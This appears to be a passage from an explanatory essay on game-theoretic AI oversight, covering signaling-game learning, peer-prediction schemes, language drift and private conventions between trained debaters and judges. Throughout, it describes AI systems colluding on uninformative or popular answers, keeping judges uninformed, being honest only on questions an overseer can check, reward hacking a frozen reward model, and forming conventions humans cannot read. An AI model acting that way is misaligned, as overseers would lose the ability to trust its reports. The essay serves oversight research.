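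Noukhovitch and colleagues studied a negotiation game from earlier work by Cao and colleagues, in which two agents had to divide a pool of items. When neither agent could communicate, the one that moved first took most of the items. When that agent was given a channel through which it could reveal or mask its proposals, it learned to mask everything. It had no trouble learning to communicate, but it earned more without communication. The researchers then changed the rule for ending the negotiation so that both agents did badly without communication, and both learned to communicate. A prover that already wins often before an uninformed judge has a similar incentive to keep the judge uninformed.

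### Refinements that come from learning

In the costly derivation game, a judge that never saw long derivations had no data from which to learn what they meant. Learning theorists avoid this problem by assuming that senders experiment. Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games*, give an example in which a sender can play "out" and get a payoff of 0, or play "in" and get a payoff that depends on the receiver's response.

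| | Receiver responds "up" | Receiver responds "down" |
|---|---|---|
| High type plays "in" | 2 | −2 |
| Low type plays "in" | 1 | −3 |

The two types are equally common, and the receiver prefers "up" if it thinks the chance of a high type is above one third. In one equilibrium, both types stay out because the receiver would believe that "in" came from a low type and answer "down". The intuitive criterion allows this equilibrium, but D1 rules it out.

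Now suppose senders initially think "down" is slightly more likely than "up", with odds of 1.1 to 1. Playing "in" once has an expected payoff of about −0.1 for a high type and −1.1 for a low type. Senders who care only about the current round never play "in", so they never learn how the receiver would respond. A patient high type accepts the small expected loss because a good response would benefit it in every later round. It keeps trying at least as long as a low type with the same experience, since it always gets 1 more from "in". The receiver eventually sees enough high types to switch to "up", which ends the bad equilibrium. With Fudenberg and He's choice of starting beliefs, this happens if senders value a payoff in the next round at least 92% as much as one now.

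Their general theorem says that when large populations of patient, long-lived players learn by Bayes' rule from their own matches, receivers' long-run beliefs about a rare signal must reflect that some types have more reason than others to try it. This rules out the equilibrium in which everyone eats quiche, because strong senders have more to gain from trying beer.

Clark and Fudenberg, in *Justified Communication Equilibrium*, add cheap talk, so a sender can play "in" and also claim to be a high type. They call a type justified for an unused signal if some reasonable response by the receiver would make that type willing to send it without making any other type strictly prefer to. In a justified communication equilibrium, every signal has at least one accompanying message that leads the receiver to respond as if the sender were a justified type. They prove that every stable outcome of their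 learning model satisfies this condition. In this model, senders can actually make the speeches that Cho and Kreps imagined, and receivers learn from experience whether to trust them.

The theorem requires receivers to be initially trusting, meaning they act on a claim until they have caught a sender making it falsely. The language must also be rich enough to express the relevant claims, and senders must be patient and play far more often than receivers. Then most receivers meet only experienced senders, and the types that would lose by making a claim have already stopped making it. If receivers start out sceptical, bad outcomes can survive. The receivers treat every newcomer as a low type, so almost nobody enters, and the few who do can't change the receivers' minds.

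Like the older refinements, this one does not rule out babbling in a pure cheap-talk game, where there is only one signal and everyone already sends it.

### What policy-gradient training has in common with these models

Policy-gradient training of language models isn't patient in the sense that Fudenberg and He assume, because it rewards an output for its payoff, not for what the developer or model might learn from trying it. But unlike Fudenberg and He's impatient sender, a language model samples its outputs at random, so it sometimes tries "in" by chance. In their example this could be enough, because if both types try "in" equally often, half the attempts come from high types, which is more than the one third that the receiver needs. If only one sender in five were a high type, high types would have to try "in" more than twice as often as low types. Training would push in that direction,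 because low types lose more from failed attempts, but it would also make both types try "in" less often.

Rare messages are also hard to learn with a plain policy gradient. Under replicator dynamics, the frequency of a message that earns more than the average grows by about the same percentage per step whether the message is rare or very rare. Under a plain policy gradient, that percentage is roughly proportional to the message's frequency, so a good proof that the model writes once in a thousand attempts spreads about ten times more slowly than one it writes once in a hundred. The basins calculated above for the proof-or-noise game are therefore probably too optimistic for a prover trained with a plain policy gradient from a low proof rate.

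Some of the assumptions fit. As theorists assume, neither player in ordinary policy-gradient training tries to steer how the other learns. Language models can also express any claim the theory needs, and a judge built from one will often start out believing plausible claims. Clark and Fudenberg's assumption about experience is harder to meet. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier, for example, sees many false claims from sneaky provers and could become sceptical of a kind of argument that honest provers also need.

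The models also treat each state or type as a separate learner with its own urn or estimates. A language model uses the same parameters for every question, so learning to bluff or be honest on one question can make it do the same on others, which none of the theorems covers.

The biggest difference between urn learners and language models is that urn learners begin with no code, while language models begin with English. Calvano and colleagues found that their learners settle on the literal vocabulary if some receivers take messages literally, or if departing from the literal meaning carries a small penalty. Developers often add a similar penalty for moving away from a model's initial behaviour. Unlike a bonus for randomness, this penalty favours whatever code the model started with, so players with shared interests are unlikely to fall back into babbling. If their interests conflict, the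 penalty only limits how far the rewards can move them from that code.

Designers can also reward communication itself. Bachrach, Eccles and colleagues, in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents performed better when trained with biases towards sending informative messages and responding to them. Both biases are necessary, because a message can carry information that nobody uses. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, describe agents whose messages predicted their own next actions but had no effect on the other agent. A developer can therefore test whether a judge still uses the debaters' messages by changing them and checking whether the verdict changes.

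## Is truth a focal point for AI systems rewarded for agreeing?

The equilibrium that players learn depends on where they start, and players who have never communicated may still start in the same place. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that people often coordinate by choosing whatever they expect each other to find obvious, which he called a focal point. Suppose two people each name a whole number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. Matching on any number is an equilibrium, and the prize is the same for each, but people tend to choose 1, 50 or 100.

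One possible way to supervise AI systems on questions that no judge can check is to put the same question to several systems that cannot communicate, and reward them for agreeing. Each system may be able to find the truth on its own, but to agree on a lie they would all have to choose the same one. There are 8,999 possible lies if the answer is a four-digit number, but only one if the question is yes-or-no. The systems can also agree on any question without looking for the truth if they share a rule, such as always choosing the first option.

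*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) compared people who simply picked an answer with people who tried to match a partner. Someone just picking a number may name a favourite, while someone trying to match can reason that 1 stands out as the first whole number. The two groups answered some questions differently, as Schelling expected, but such questions were fairly few, and people may only have been guessing what their partners would pick. Later experiments support Schelling mostly in games where the players' interests coincide, as they do when AI systems are rewarded for agreeing but not in zero-sum debate.

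### Two graders

Suppose two graders each judge whether a proof is valid. Half the proofs are valid, and each grader sees the right answer 80% of the time, with independent errors. Each earns 1 when they agree and 0 when they don't. If both are honest, they agree when both are right (0.64) or both are wrong (0.04), so each earns 0.68 on average. Honesty is an equilibrium, because a grader who sees "yes" expects an honest partner to say "yes" 68% of the time. Both always saying "yes" is also an equilibrium, and it earns each grader 1.

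The honest equilibrium is also fragile. Suppose graders are paired at random from a large group in which 27% always say "yes". A grader who sees "no" now expects its partner to say "no" slightly less than half the time (0.73 × 0.68), so it does better to say "yes". This can happen even when everyone else is honest. If 90% of the proofs are valid, a grader who sees "no" expects an honest partner to agree only 38% of the time.

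One remedy is to subtract the rate at which one grader's answer to one question matches the other grader's answer to a different question. This rate measures how often they would agree if their answers didn't depend on the particular proof.

| Both graders | Agreement on the same question | Agreement across questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always say "yes" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
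| Reverse "yes" and "no" | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The correction also restores the incentive to report honestly when 90% of the proofs are valid. A partner says "no" to 26% of all proofs but to 38% of those where the grader sees "no", so reporting "no" on those proofs raises the grader's score.

Let *d* be how much more often a grader says "yes" after seeing "yes" than after seeing "no". It is 1 for an honest grader, −1 for one that reverses its answers and 0 for one that always says the same thing. The average score is then 0.18 × *d*₁ × *d*₂. If both graders start at 0, neither can gain by changing alone, so babbling is still an equilibrium. But it is no longer strict, and once both drift slightly towards honesty, or both towards reversal, each gains by going further in that direction. The correction therefore removes the reward for constant answers but rewards honesty and reversal equally,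 so which one the graders learn depends on where they start. If both follow the gradient of their score at the same speed, they become honest when their starting values add up to more than zero. This would probably be true of language models, because they already use "yes" to mean yes.

### Peer prediction and the truth serum

Peer prediction schemes reward people by comparing their reports. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) describes the basic idea as using each person's information to predict other people's, and paying according to how good the prediction is. In the grading example, the designer could turn a report of "yes" into a 68% forecast that the partner says "yes", and a report of "no" into a 32% forecast. The grader then loses the square of the forecast's error. This penalty is a proper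 scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability it believes.

An honest grader with an honest partner loses 0.218 on average, while one that misreports loses 0.347, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if both always say "yes", each loses only 0.102. Kong and Schoenebeck identify two main weaknesses of the original scheme. It has other equilibria like this one, which often reward graders more than honesty does, and the designer has to know the relevant probabilities, such as the 68%, in advance.

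Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't need that knowledge because it asks everyone for both an answer and a forecast of how others will answer. It rewards accurate forecasts and answers that turn out to be more common than forecast. Suppose a large crowd of graders like those above judges a valid proof. The 80% who see "yes" forecast that 68% will say "yes", and the rest forecast 32%. Their forecasts average about 60%, but 80% actually say "yes", so that answer earns a bonus. A grader that sees "yes" thinks "yes" is more likely than "no" to beat its forecast, so it does best to say what it saw. Kong and Schoenebeck point out that Prelec's proof needs a very large crowd. The proof also shows only that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward than honesty, so many may give the same reward.

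### Why reversed labels are hard to remove

Kong and Schoenebeck prove that a designer who knows nothing in advance about how the answers are distributed cannot reward honesty more than every relabelled version of it. Suppose 70% of proofs are valid in one world and 70% are invalid in another, and the worlds are otherwise mirror images. Graders who swap the labels in the first world send the same reports as honest graders in the second, so any scheme based on reports alone gives both groups the same reward. If honesty always earned more than swapping, honest graders would earn more in the first world than in the second. By the same argument, they would also earn more in the second than in the first, which is impossible.

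Kong and Schoenebeck also built a scheme that does nearly as well as this limit allows. Each agent gives an answer and a forecast. It gains by forecasting well, and loses if its forecast differs from that of an agent who gave the same answer. Each agent also receives a payment that rises when agents with different answers make different forecasts. This payment depends only on other agents' reports, so it changes how much agents earn in each equilibrium without changing their incentives. If everyone always says "yes", no two agents give different answers, so there are no such differences to reward. Other ways of discarding information also bring forecasts closer together, which lowers the payment.

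The resulting theorem is for three or more agents and needs some technical assumptions about their information. Under these conditions, honesty gives a strictly higher reward than any other symmetric equilibrium (one in which all agents use the same strategy), except honesty with the answers relabelled, which gives the same reward. Small groups can still do better with asymmetric strategies. For example, if there are as many agents as possible answers, each agent can always give an answer that no other agent gives, so their forecasts differ even though their answers contain no information. In large groups, no equilibrium gives a much higher reward than honesty.

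Kong and Schoenebeck regard relabelling as unnatural and risky because it takes extreme coordination. The focal-point argument is convincing here, since honesty is a much more natural choice for speakers of ordinary English than a code in which every label is swapped. It is less convincing as a general reason to expect players to reach the equilibrium with the highest rewards. In the proof-or-noise game, for example, the players can settle on the worse equilibrium even though both would get higher rewards in the honest one.

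A designer who knows more can rule out relabelling as well. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer knows what each type of agent believes about the others, and score each report by how well the corresponding beliefs predict the other reports. In their example, two agents are each of high or low type. Half the time both are high, and otherwise exactly one is, with either equally likely. A high agent therefore gives a probability of two thirds that the other is high, and a low agent is certain of it. Their scoring rule gives an agent these scores:

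| | Other agent reports high | Other agent reports low |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports high | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports low | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, a high agent earns 5/9 on average by telling the truth and 1/3 by lying, and a low agent earns 1 by telling the truth and 7/9 by lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but swapping the labels is not. If both agents swapped them, a high agent would expect the other to report low two thirds of the time. It would then earn −1/3 on average by reporting low, as the swap requires, and 1/3 by reporting high.

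But the table has another equilibrium, in which one agent always reports high and the other always reports low. The first earns 1/9 and would get −1 by switching, while the second earns 1 and would get 7/9. Neither report depends on the agent's type. Bergemann and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium but leave full implementation, in which every equilibrium gives the desired result, to later work. Another scheme in the same paper, which couples the agents' rewards, has a unique equilibrium. Their peer-scoring scheme also controls what the agents do, by cancelling each agent's private gain from the chosen action and attaching an infinite penalty to every other action. Training can only approximate such penalties, and a developer rarely knows a model's preferences and beliefs precisely enough to cancel its private gain.

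### Things that are easier to agree on than the truth

Separate systems can all detect features other than truth that vary from question to question. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the example of students grading each other's essays. Students can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance, so they can base their grades on these without reading it.

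Suppose that half the proofs in the grading example have neat formatting, unrelated to their validity. If both graders call the neat proofs valid and the others invalid, they agree on every proof, and their verdicts match on half of all pairs of different proofs. Their score is therefore 0.5, nearly three times the score for honest grading. Subtracting agreement across different proofs removes the reward for always giving the same answer, but not the reward for judging by formatting. Gao and colleagues prove that every scheme of this kind, if it uses only the agents' reports and no advance knowledge of their information, has situations where honesty is not the best equilibrium for everyone. If finding the truth takes effort and noticing a cue such as formatting does not, there are situations where every agent prefers the cue.

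The overseer's existing opinion can serve as a cue too. Suppose each of two systems can predict, with 95% accuracy and independent errors, whether the overseer expects "yes" or "no", and the overseer expects each equally often. Reporting that prediction earns them 0.405. Honest systems earn only 0.18 with 80% accuracy, 0.32 with 90% and 0.48 with 99%. At 99%, they earn more than by predicting the overseer, but still less than with a cue that everyone reads perfectly. So truth may become easier to coordinate on as systems improve, provided they don't also become better at predicting the overseer.

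Shared errors raise the score in the same way. Two graders that make exactly the same mistakes score 0.5, even if both are right only 80% of the time. A grader that knows the truth but can predict an honest partner's mistakes would score higher by repeating them.

Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler approach, in which the designer checks a random fraction of the reports against a trusted evaluator, rewards agreement with the evaluator on those, and gives a fixed reward for the rest. A grader's reward then doesn't depend on what the other graders do. Suppose the effort of grading a proof honestly is equivalent to losing 0.03 in reward, and the evaluator is always right. With the same correction for chance agreement, an honest grader scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on a checked proof, and one that judges by formatting scores 0. Honest grading is therefore the best strategy, whatever the others do,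 once the designer checks more than 10% of the proofs.

If the designer instead rewards agreement between graders on the unchecked proofs, the designer has to check many more proofs. The honest equilibrium gives graders a higher reward than the formatting equilibrium only when the designer checks over 56% of the proofs, and the formatting equilibrium disappears only above 66%. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, all the schemes of this type they knew of need at least as many checks to make honesty the equilibrium with the highest reward as it takes to make honesty a dominant strategy without peer prediction. Overseers of AI systems can run such checks only on questions where they have a trusted answer. A capable system might learn to recognise those questions and be honest only on them.

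### How well do language models coordinate?

People do not always reach the honest equilibrium. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which participants in peer-prediction schemes reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

Language models can coordinate on questions that have no correct answer. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question offers several answers, and the only aim is to choose the same one as the other player. The models often did as well as people or better, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions, where the models tended to choose central options. The models' advantage was largest when they were simply told to pick an answer, which suggests that much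 of their agreement comes from a tendency to produce similar outputs rather than from reasoning about one another.

More reasoning did not improve coordination. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, often reasoned at length and then chose the first option in a shuffled list. A designer can counter that habit by shuffling the options separately for each system. Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups, so using different families should also make it harder to agree on an arbitrary answer. But Aharon and colleagues found that a short prompt asking for the most culturally relevant option raised mixed groups to human performance or above. Systems that all aim for the popular answer may therefore agree despite both precautions. Systems that interact repeatedly can also develop their own conventions.

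These experiments weaken the hope that separate systems could not coordinate on a lie. They do not show how often systems would follow a cue instead of the truth, because none of the questions had a true answer.

### Rewarding only what an answer adds

A designer can respond to the problem of cues by refusing to pay for agreement that was already predictable from the question. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a scheme that makes this possible. A model called the expert estimates the probability of one participant's answer, first without any help and then after seeing another participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability:

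log P(first answer | second answer) − log P(first answer).

If the expert can see each proof's formatting and knows that the graders go by it, it can predict their answers, so they score zero. Honest graders now score higher, averaging 0.066 (in natural logarithms), because their answers move the expert's forecast from 50% to 68% or 32%. Gao and colleagues' impossibility results do not rule this out because they cover schemes that use only the agents' reports, whereas the expert also sees the question. An expert that could predict the overseer's opinion would likewise remove the reward for repeating it. Participants would still be rewarded for following cues that only they can detect.

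A stronger expert can detect more cues, but it can also work out more of the truth by itself, so an honest answer adds less. This may partly explain why small experts sometimes did better in Qiu and colleagues' tests. The scores of an expert with 0.5 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.19 with whether answers were correct, compared with −0.16 for an expert with 7 billion. An ordinary judge model with 7 billion parameters, which graded the answers directly, reached 0.24. Peer prediction's advantage appeared when participants were far larger than the model assessing them. Judge models did worse than random guessing at identifying deceptive participants 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size ratio was over 100.

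Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward. They also prove that when priors differ, honesty is an approximate equilibrium, provided that there are enough participants and experts from the same population. For example, if the two constants that measure variation in beliefs add up to 2, this second theorem requires about 1,300 participants and as many experts to keep the gain from lying on a yes-or-no question below 0.1 with 95% probability. Neither theorem covers collusion.

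In the training experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert was a model with 135 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy without using answers known to be correct, and worked better than rewards from a 7-billion-parameter judge. However, the training used a fixed set of pairs, so the participants could not adapt to one another's strategies. The experiment shows that the score can reward honest answers when most participants are honest, but not which equilibrium the participants would reach if they all learned together.

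The tests with more deceptive participants give mixed evidence on collusion. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and results varied when three were. Qiu and colleagues also used the smaller expert to test whether a participant would gain by switching from honesty to deception while the others kept their answers. Overall, switching brought no gain, even when the other three were deceptive.

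That comparison is the right way to judge whether mutual deception is an equilibrium, and the result is encouraging. But the deceptive participants were only prompted to deceive and had not been trained to tell matching lies. If they had learned to coordinate, an honest participant might have found their answers much harder to predict.

### Errors that every system believes

Checking whether AI systems agree can't expose an error that they all believe. They would be reporting honestly, so even a perfect scheme for eliciting their beliefs would give the judge the wrong answer. This is a different problem from having systems that know the truth but choose the popular answer, though the two may look the same from outside.

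When most systems are wrong, peer prediction can sometimes identify the minority that is right. Qiu and colleagues argue that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess the mistakes others will make, but not the other way round. The truth serum can exploit this asymmetry. Suppose 60% of systems repeat a common misconception and forecast that 90% will do so. The other 40% give the correct answer and forecast that 70% will repeat the misconception. On average, the systems forecast that less than 20% will give the correct answer. Since 40% do, the correct answer is more common than predicted and earns the bonus, even though most systems reject it.

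Qiu and colleagues' score does not automatically favour the better-informed participant in this way. If the expert applied the rules of probability perfectly, each of two answers would make the other more likely by the same factor, so both participants would receive the same score from that comparison. Their scores can differ only because of the expert's limitations or comparisons with other participants.

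Their results suggest that popular errors could be a problem in some subjects. Across categories of mathematics questions, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80, and in physics it was 0.75. It was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where the score tended to be higher when accuracy was lower. Qiu and colleagues suspect that their method resists deception better in science and mathematics because models' prior beliefs differ less there. Shared misconceptions could also explain the result for general knowledge, but the experiment did not test for them. Such a test would use questions on which most models are known to give the same wrong answer, and measure whether training on peer scores makes that answer more common.

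## How do judges and debaters trained together drift into private conventions?

Graders who swap "yes" and "no" can score as well as honest ones, and a debater and a learned judge can swap meanings in the same way. Suppose a prover writes "line 3" when it means line 5 and "line 5" when it means line 3, and the verifier has learned to swap them back. This pair reaches the same verdicts and earns the same rewards as a pair that uses the words normally. More generally, if we shuffle the meanings of the messages in any equilibrium and the judge undoes the shuffle, nobody's payoff changes, so the result is also an equilibrium. With ten messages that all mean different things, there are 3,628,800 such versions, all with the same rewards.

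A fixed judge removes this freedom because it doesn't learn to undo the shuffle. A rule that ties words to something outside the game also helps, such as requiring every quotation to appear word for word in the source text.

The relabelled equilibria are still honest, in that the judge reaches correct answers. They become a problem when a person replaces the learned judge or reads the transcripts to check its work.

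Opposed debaters can't sustain a phrase, private or public, that means "my answer is right". But each benefits when the judge follows its argument, so they can still share a private shorthand for what their claims refer to. A helpful prover and its verifier benefit from the same verdict, so they have even more room for private conventions.

### Captions that only the trained listener understood

In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman distinguish three kinds of language drift. In structural drift, messages stop being grammatical, as when one of their speakers produced "it is camping camping". In semantic drift, words change their meaning, as when another used "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, a message can be fluent and literally true, but the trained listener infers something from it that a person would not.

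The speaker saw two cartoon scenes and knew which was the target. The listener saw the same scenes and had to pick the target from the speaker's message, and both earned a reward if the listener chose correctly. The table shows how often listeners chose correctly when the two scenes were similar. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| How the speaker learned | Listener trained with it | Human listener |
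|---|---|---|
| From reward alone, with no prior language | 98% | 50% |
| From human captions alone | 77% | 78% |
| From captions, then from reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the original language | 79% | 69% |
| From captions and reward together | 94% | 71% |
| By choosing among captions from a frozen model | 92% | 81% |

The speaker with no prior language did best with its own listener, and people could not understand it at all.

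In another test, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target image, which ruled out structural and semantic drift. When only the choice of caption was trainable, the joint listener succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When training could also change the speaker's image-processing network, the joint listener succeeded 92% of the time and people 90%. When training could change both players' image networks, the joint listener succeeded 96% of the time and people 88%.

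In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, so people had to guess. The trained listener still picked the right scene. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had come to use the sentence for something more specific, such as a yellow hat or a darker image.

Human accuracy fell only slightly, from 92% to 88%. If each version received 400 human judgments, as the speakers in the main comparison did, that fall is just under two standard errors. The joint listener's improvement is clearer, and human accuracy did not improve with it. Better captions were also available. When a person who could see both scenes chose the caption, other people found the target 97% of the time.

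Pragmatic drift isn't inevitable, however. One speaker scored each machine-written caption by how well it would help an imagined listener identify the target. Its actual listener identified the target 83% of the time, and human listeners did so 86% of the time.

### Freezing the judge has its own cost

Lazaridou and colleagues also trained speakers with a fixed listener, which had been trained on well-chosen human captions. Human accuracy rose from 81% to 86% for the speaker that chose among machine-written captions, and from 69% to 75% for the speaker fine-tuned with a penalty. It fell from 71% to 68% for the speaker that learned from captions and reward together. The caption-choosing speaker did better with the fixed listener (93%) than with people, so it may still have been exploiting quirks of that listener.

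A fixed judge's mistakes can do much more harm when a model is trained hard against that judge. *Cooper* (2025) describes a language model trained on mathematics with a frozen reward model. After about 120 steps, its accuracy on a test set fell from 58% to below 52%, while its training reward rose to nearly 1. When the reward model was trained alongside it, accuracy reached 58.05% and the reward stayed around 0.5. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a model and evaluator trained together can settle on shared hallucinations unless something outside the pair corrects them.

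*RL Tango* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a solution generator and a verifier together, and rewards the verifier for correctly judging whether the final answer is right. Early on, most solutions are wrong, so the rewards mostly favour rejecting them, and the verifier's training can collapse. Babbling arises in a similar way in the proof-or-noise game. *RL Tango* counters the collapse by giving more weight to whichever kind of solution, correct or incorrect, is rarer.

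Work that trains the judge together with two debaters is harder to find. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), for example, the judge stays frozen while the debaters learn. A study of joint training could give the same transcripts to the trained judge and to people, as the caption study did, and see whether the gap between their judgments grows. A growing gap might only mean that the judge is getting better at the subject. A second judge, trained on the same questions but with other debaters, would help to distinguish subject knowledge from private conventions, because it would gain the knowledge without learning the first group's conventions.

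### Conventions without any training

Language models can form conventions even when their weights don't change. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, put 24 copies of a model in a group and repeatedly paired two at random. Each of the two picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if their letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy saw only its own last five rounds and wasn't told that it belonged to a group. Every group still settled on a single letter, and so did groups of 200.

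The letter a group settled on was often predictable, but not from how a single copy chose without any history. When Llama-3.1-70B had to choose between Q and M with no history, it chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Yet all 40 groups settled on M. The bias came from how the model reacted to its history. A copy that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters reversed, a copy chose Q only 45% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's groups split more evenly, with 26 settling on one letter and 14 on the other, a difference that could be chance.

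A developer who tests a debater or judge alone could therefore miss a bias that appears only when the systems interact over many rounds.

Ashery and colleagues then planted copies that always used the other letter, to see how many were needed to overturn an established convention. The stronger convention is the one that groups were more likely to reach on their own.

| Model | To overturn the stronger convention | To overturn the weaker one |
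|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10 of 24 | none needed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama-2-70B | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Groups of Llama-3.1-70B abandoned the weaker convention without any planted copies. A designer might use the same effect to protect ordinary language by mixing in players that always use words in their usual sense. It is hard to estimate from these results how many such players debate would need, because the share needed here ranged from 2% to 67% and the letters had no prior meaning.

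### Holding on to ordinary language

One remedy is the usual penalty for moving away from a model's initial behaviour, typically based on the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. In the caption study, this penalty restored most of the grammar. A separate language model gave the speaker's messages an average log-probability of −442 without the penalty and −12 with it, close to the −9 of the original captioning model. But people's accuracy rose only from 62% to 69%, still below the 78% they reached with the original model.

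Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that any limit on language drift also limits the reward a model can reach. This doesn't show that high reward requires less readable text, because they measure drift by the KL divergence from human text and count the final answer as part of the text. The highest reward goes to a model that always gives the answer most likely to be correct. Since people sometimes give other answers, this model counts as infinitely far from human language even if it writes perfect English. They acknowledge that the drift can lie entirely in the answers, but argue that when a model gives right answers after reasoning that leads people to wrong ones, the meaning of the reasoning changes too. They leave open how much a practical limit on drift would reduce the reward.

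In their experiments, they trained three small models on school mathematics, rewarding only the final answer, and asked other models to guess that answer from part of the written reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, this reasoning was harder to follow than reasoning learned by imitating worked solutions. Copies of the same model trained with different random seeds also had more trouble following each other's reasoning than imitation-trained copies did. Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, showed neither effect. A judge that has learned to read one debater may therefore struggle to follow another trained from the same starting model on the same data.

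Seeded iterated learning lets the language drift for a while, then filters out much of the change. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) begin by copying the speaker. The copy, called the teacher, trains on the task with a listener and then writes example messages. The original speaker, called the student, imitates these messages for a limited number of steps. The listener then adapts to the student, and the cycle repeats with a new copy. A short period of imitation passes on regular patterns better than odd ones, so the student improves at the task without picking up most of the teacher's private usage.

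They tested this on two models that translated French into German by way of English and received training feedback only on the German. In BLEU points, which measure overlap with a reference translation, the German score started at 15.7 and the English score at 29.4.

| Training method | Change in German | Change in English |
|---|---|---|
| Train both models together | +11.3 | −10.2 |
| Freeze the French-to-English model | +5.3 | 0 |
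| Seeded iterated learning | +12.6 | about 0 |

When the researchers stopped the cycle and continued with ordinary joint training, the English deteriorated quickly while the German kept improving, so the method limits drift only while it is running. Mixing in training on human translations also preserved the English, but the weight that preserved it best lowered the German score by 3.6 points. A follow-up by the same group, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), combined the two methods because the supervised one tended to collapse late in training and the iterated one fitted human text less well.

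Pragmatic drift would not necessarily show up in any of these scores. "Mike has a hat" was good English and an accurate caption, so comparing it with human captions would not have revealed the drift.

### Training for play with strangers

Changing partners makes it harder for two players to develop a private convention, but the whole group can still adopt one. Hu, Lerer and colleagues found in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) that training in a population did not teach agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners at Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other limited hints.

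Other-play is a training method that keeps players from relying on arbitrary conventions. Suppose two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Players trained together settle on one of the nine and score 1, but when each is paired with a stranger trained the same way, they match only one time in nine. Other-play randomly shuffles the labels of the 1-point levers for each player in every training episode. The players can no longer agree on a particular 1-point lever, so they learn to choose the 0.9-point lever. Strangers trained with other-play learn the same choice, so they match when paired.

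In Hanabi, where the colours are interchangeable, ordinary agents scored 24.0 out of 25 with the partner they had trained with and 2.5 with separately trained partners. Other-play raised the score with separately trained partners to 15.3 and left the score with the training partner almost unchanged. Adding a training task that rewarded agents for predicting which cards were playable raised the score with separately trained partners to 22.1. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with an ordinary one.

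This is difficult to apply to debate because English words are not interchangeable. Shuffling all of them would destroy ordinary meanings along with private ones. A designer could still shuffle details that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the debaters' names, the order of the answers and who speaks first, but any convention built on wording would remain. Even in Hanabi, one other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that survives any shuffling of the colours.

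Other-play can also leave several best strategies that don't work with one another. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, add a rule for choosing among them and prove it optimal. But they point out that the choice is arbitrary, and other-play was meant to avoid arbitrary choices.

Designers can also check directly whether agents mean the same thing by a term. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) tests agents on the same events and certifies only the terms they apply in nearly the same way. Restricting fine-tuned language models to certified terms reduced their disagreements by 51%. In an oversight game, people would have to take the test too, because a debater and its judge may agree on a meaning that nobody else shares.

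### Readable messages can still be false

Keeping players close to a starting model can also decide which equilibrium they reach. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses this to choose among a language model's answers without retraining it. One player, the generator, is told "correct" or "incorrect" and picks an answer from a list. The other, the discriminator, sees only the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both score 1 if the guess is right. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, answering "Honolulu" for correct and "Nairobi" for incorrect is an equilibrium, but so is the reverse. To choose between them, the method penalises both players for moving away from their starting policies, which come from asking the language model to answer the question and to grade the possible answers.

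A version with only these two answers shows how the selection works. Let *x* be the probability that each player matches "Honolulu" with correct and "Nairobi" with incorrect, let *x*₀ be its starting value, and let *λ* be the weight of the penalty. In equilibrium,

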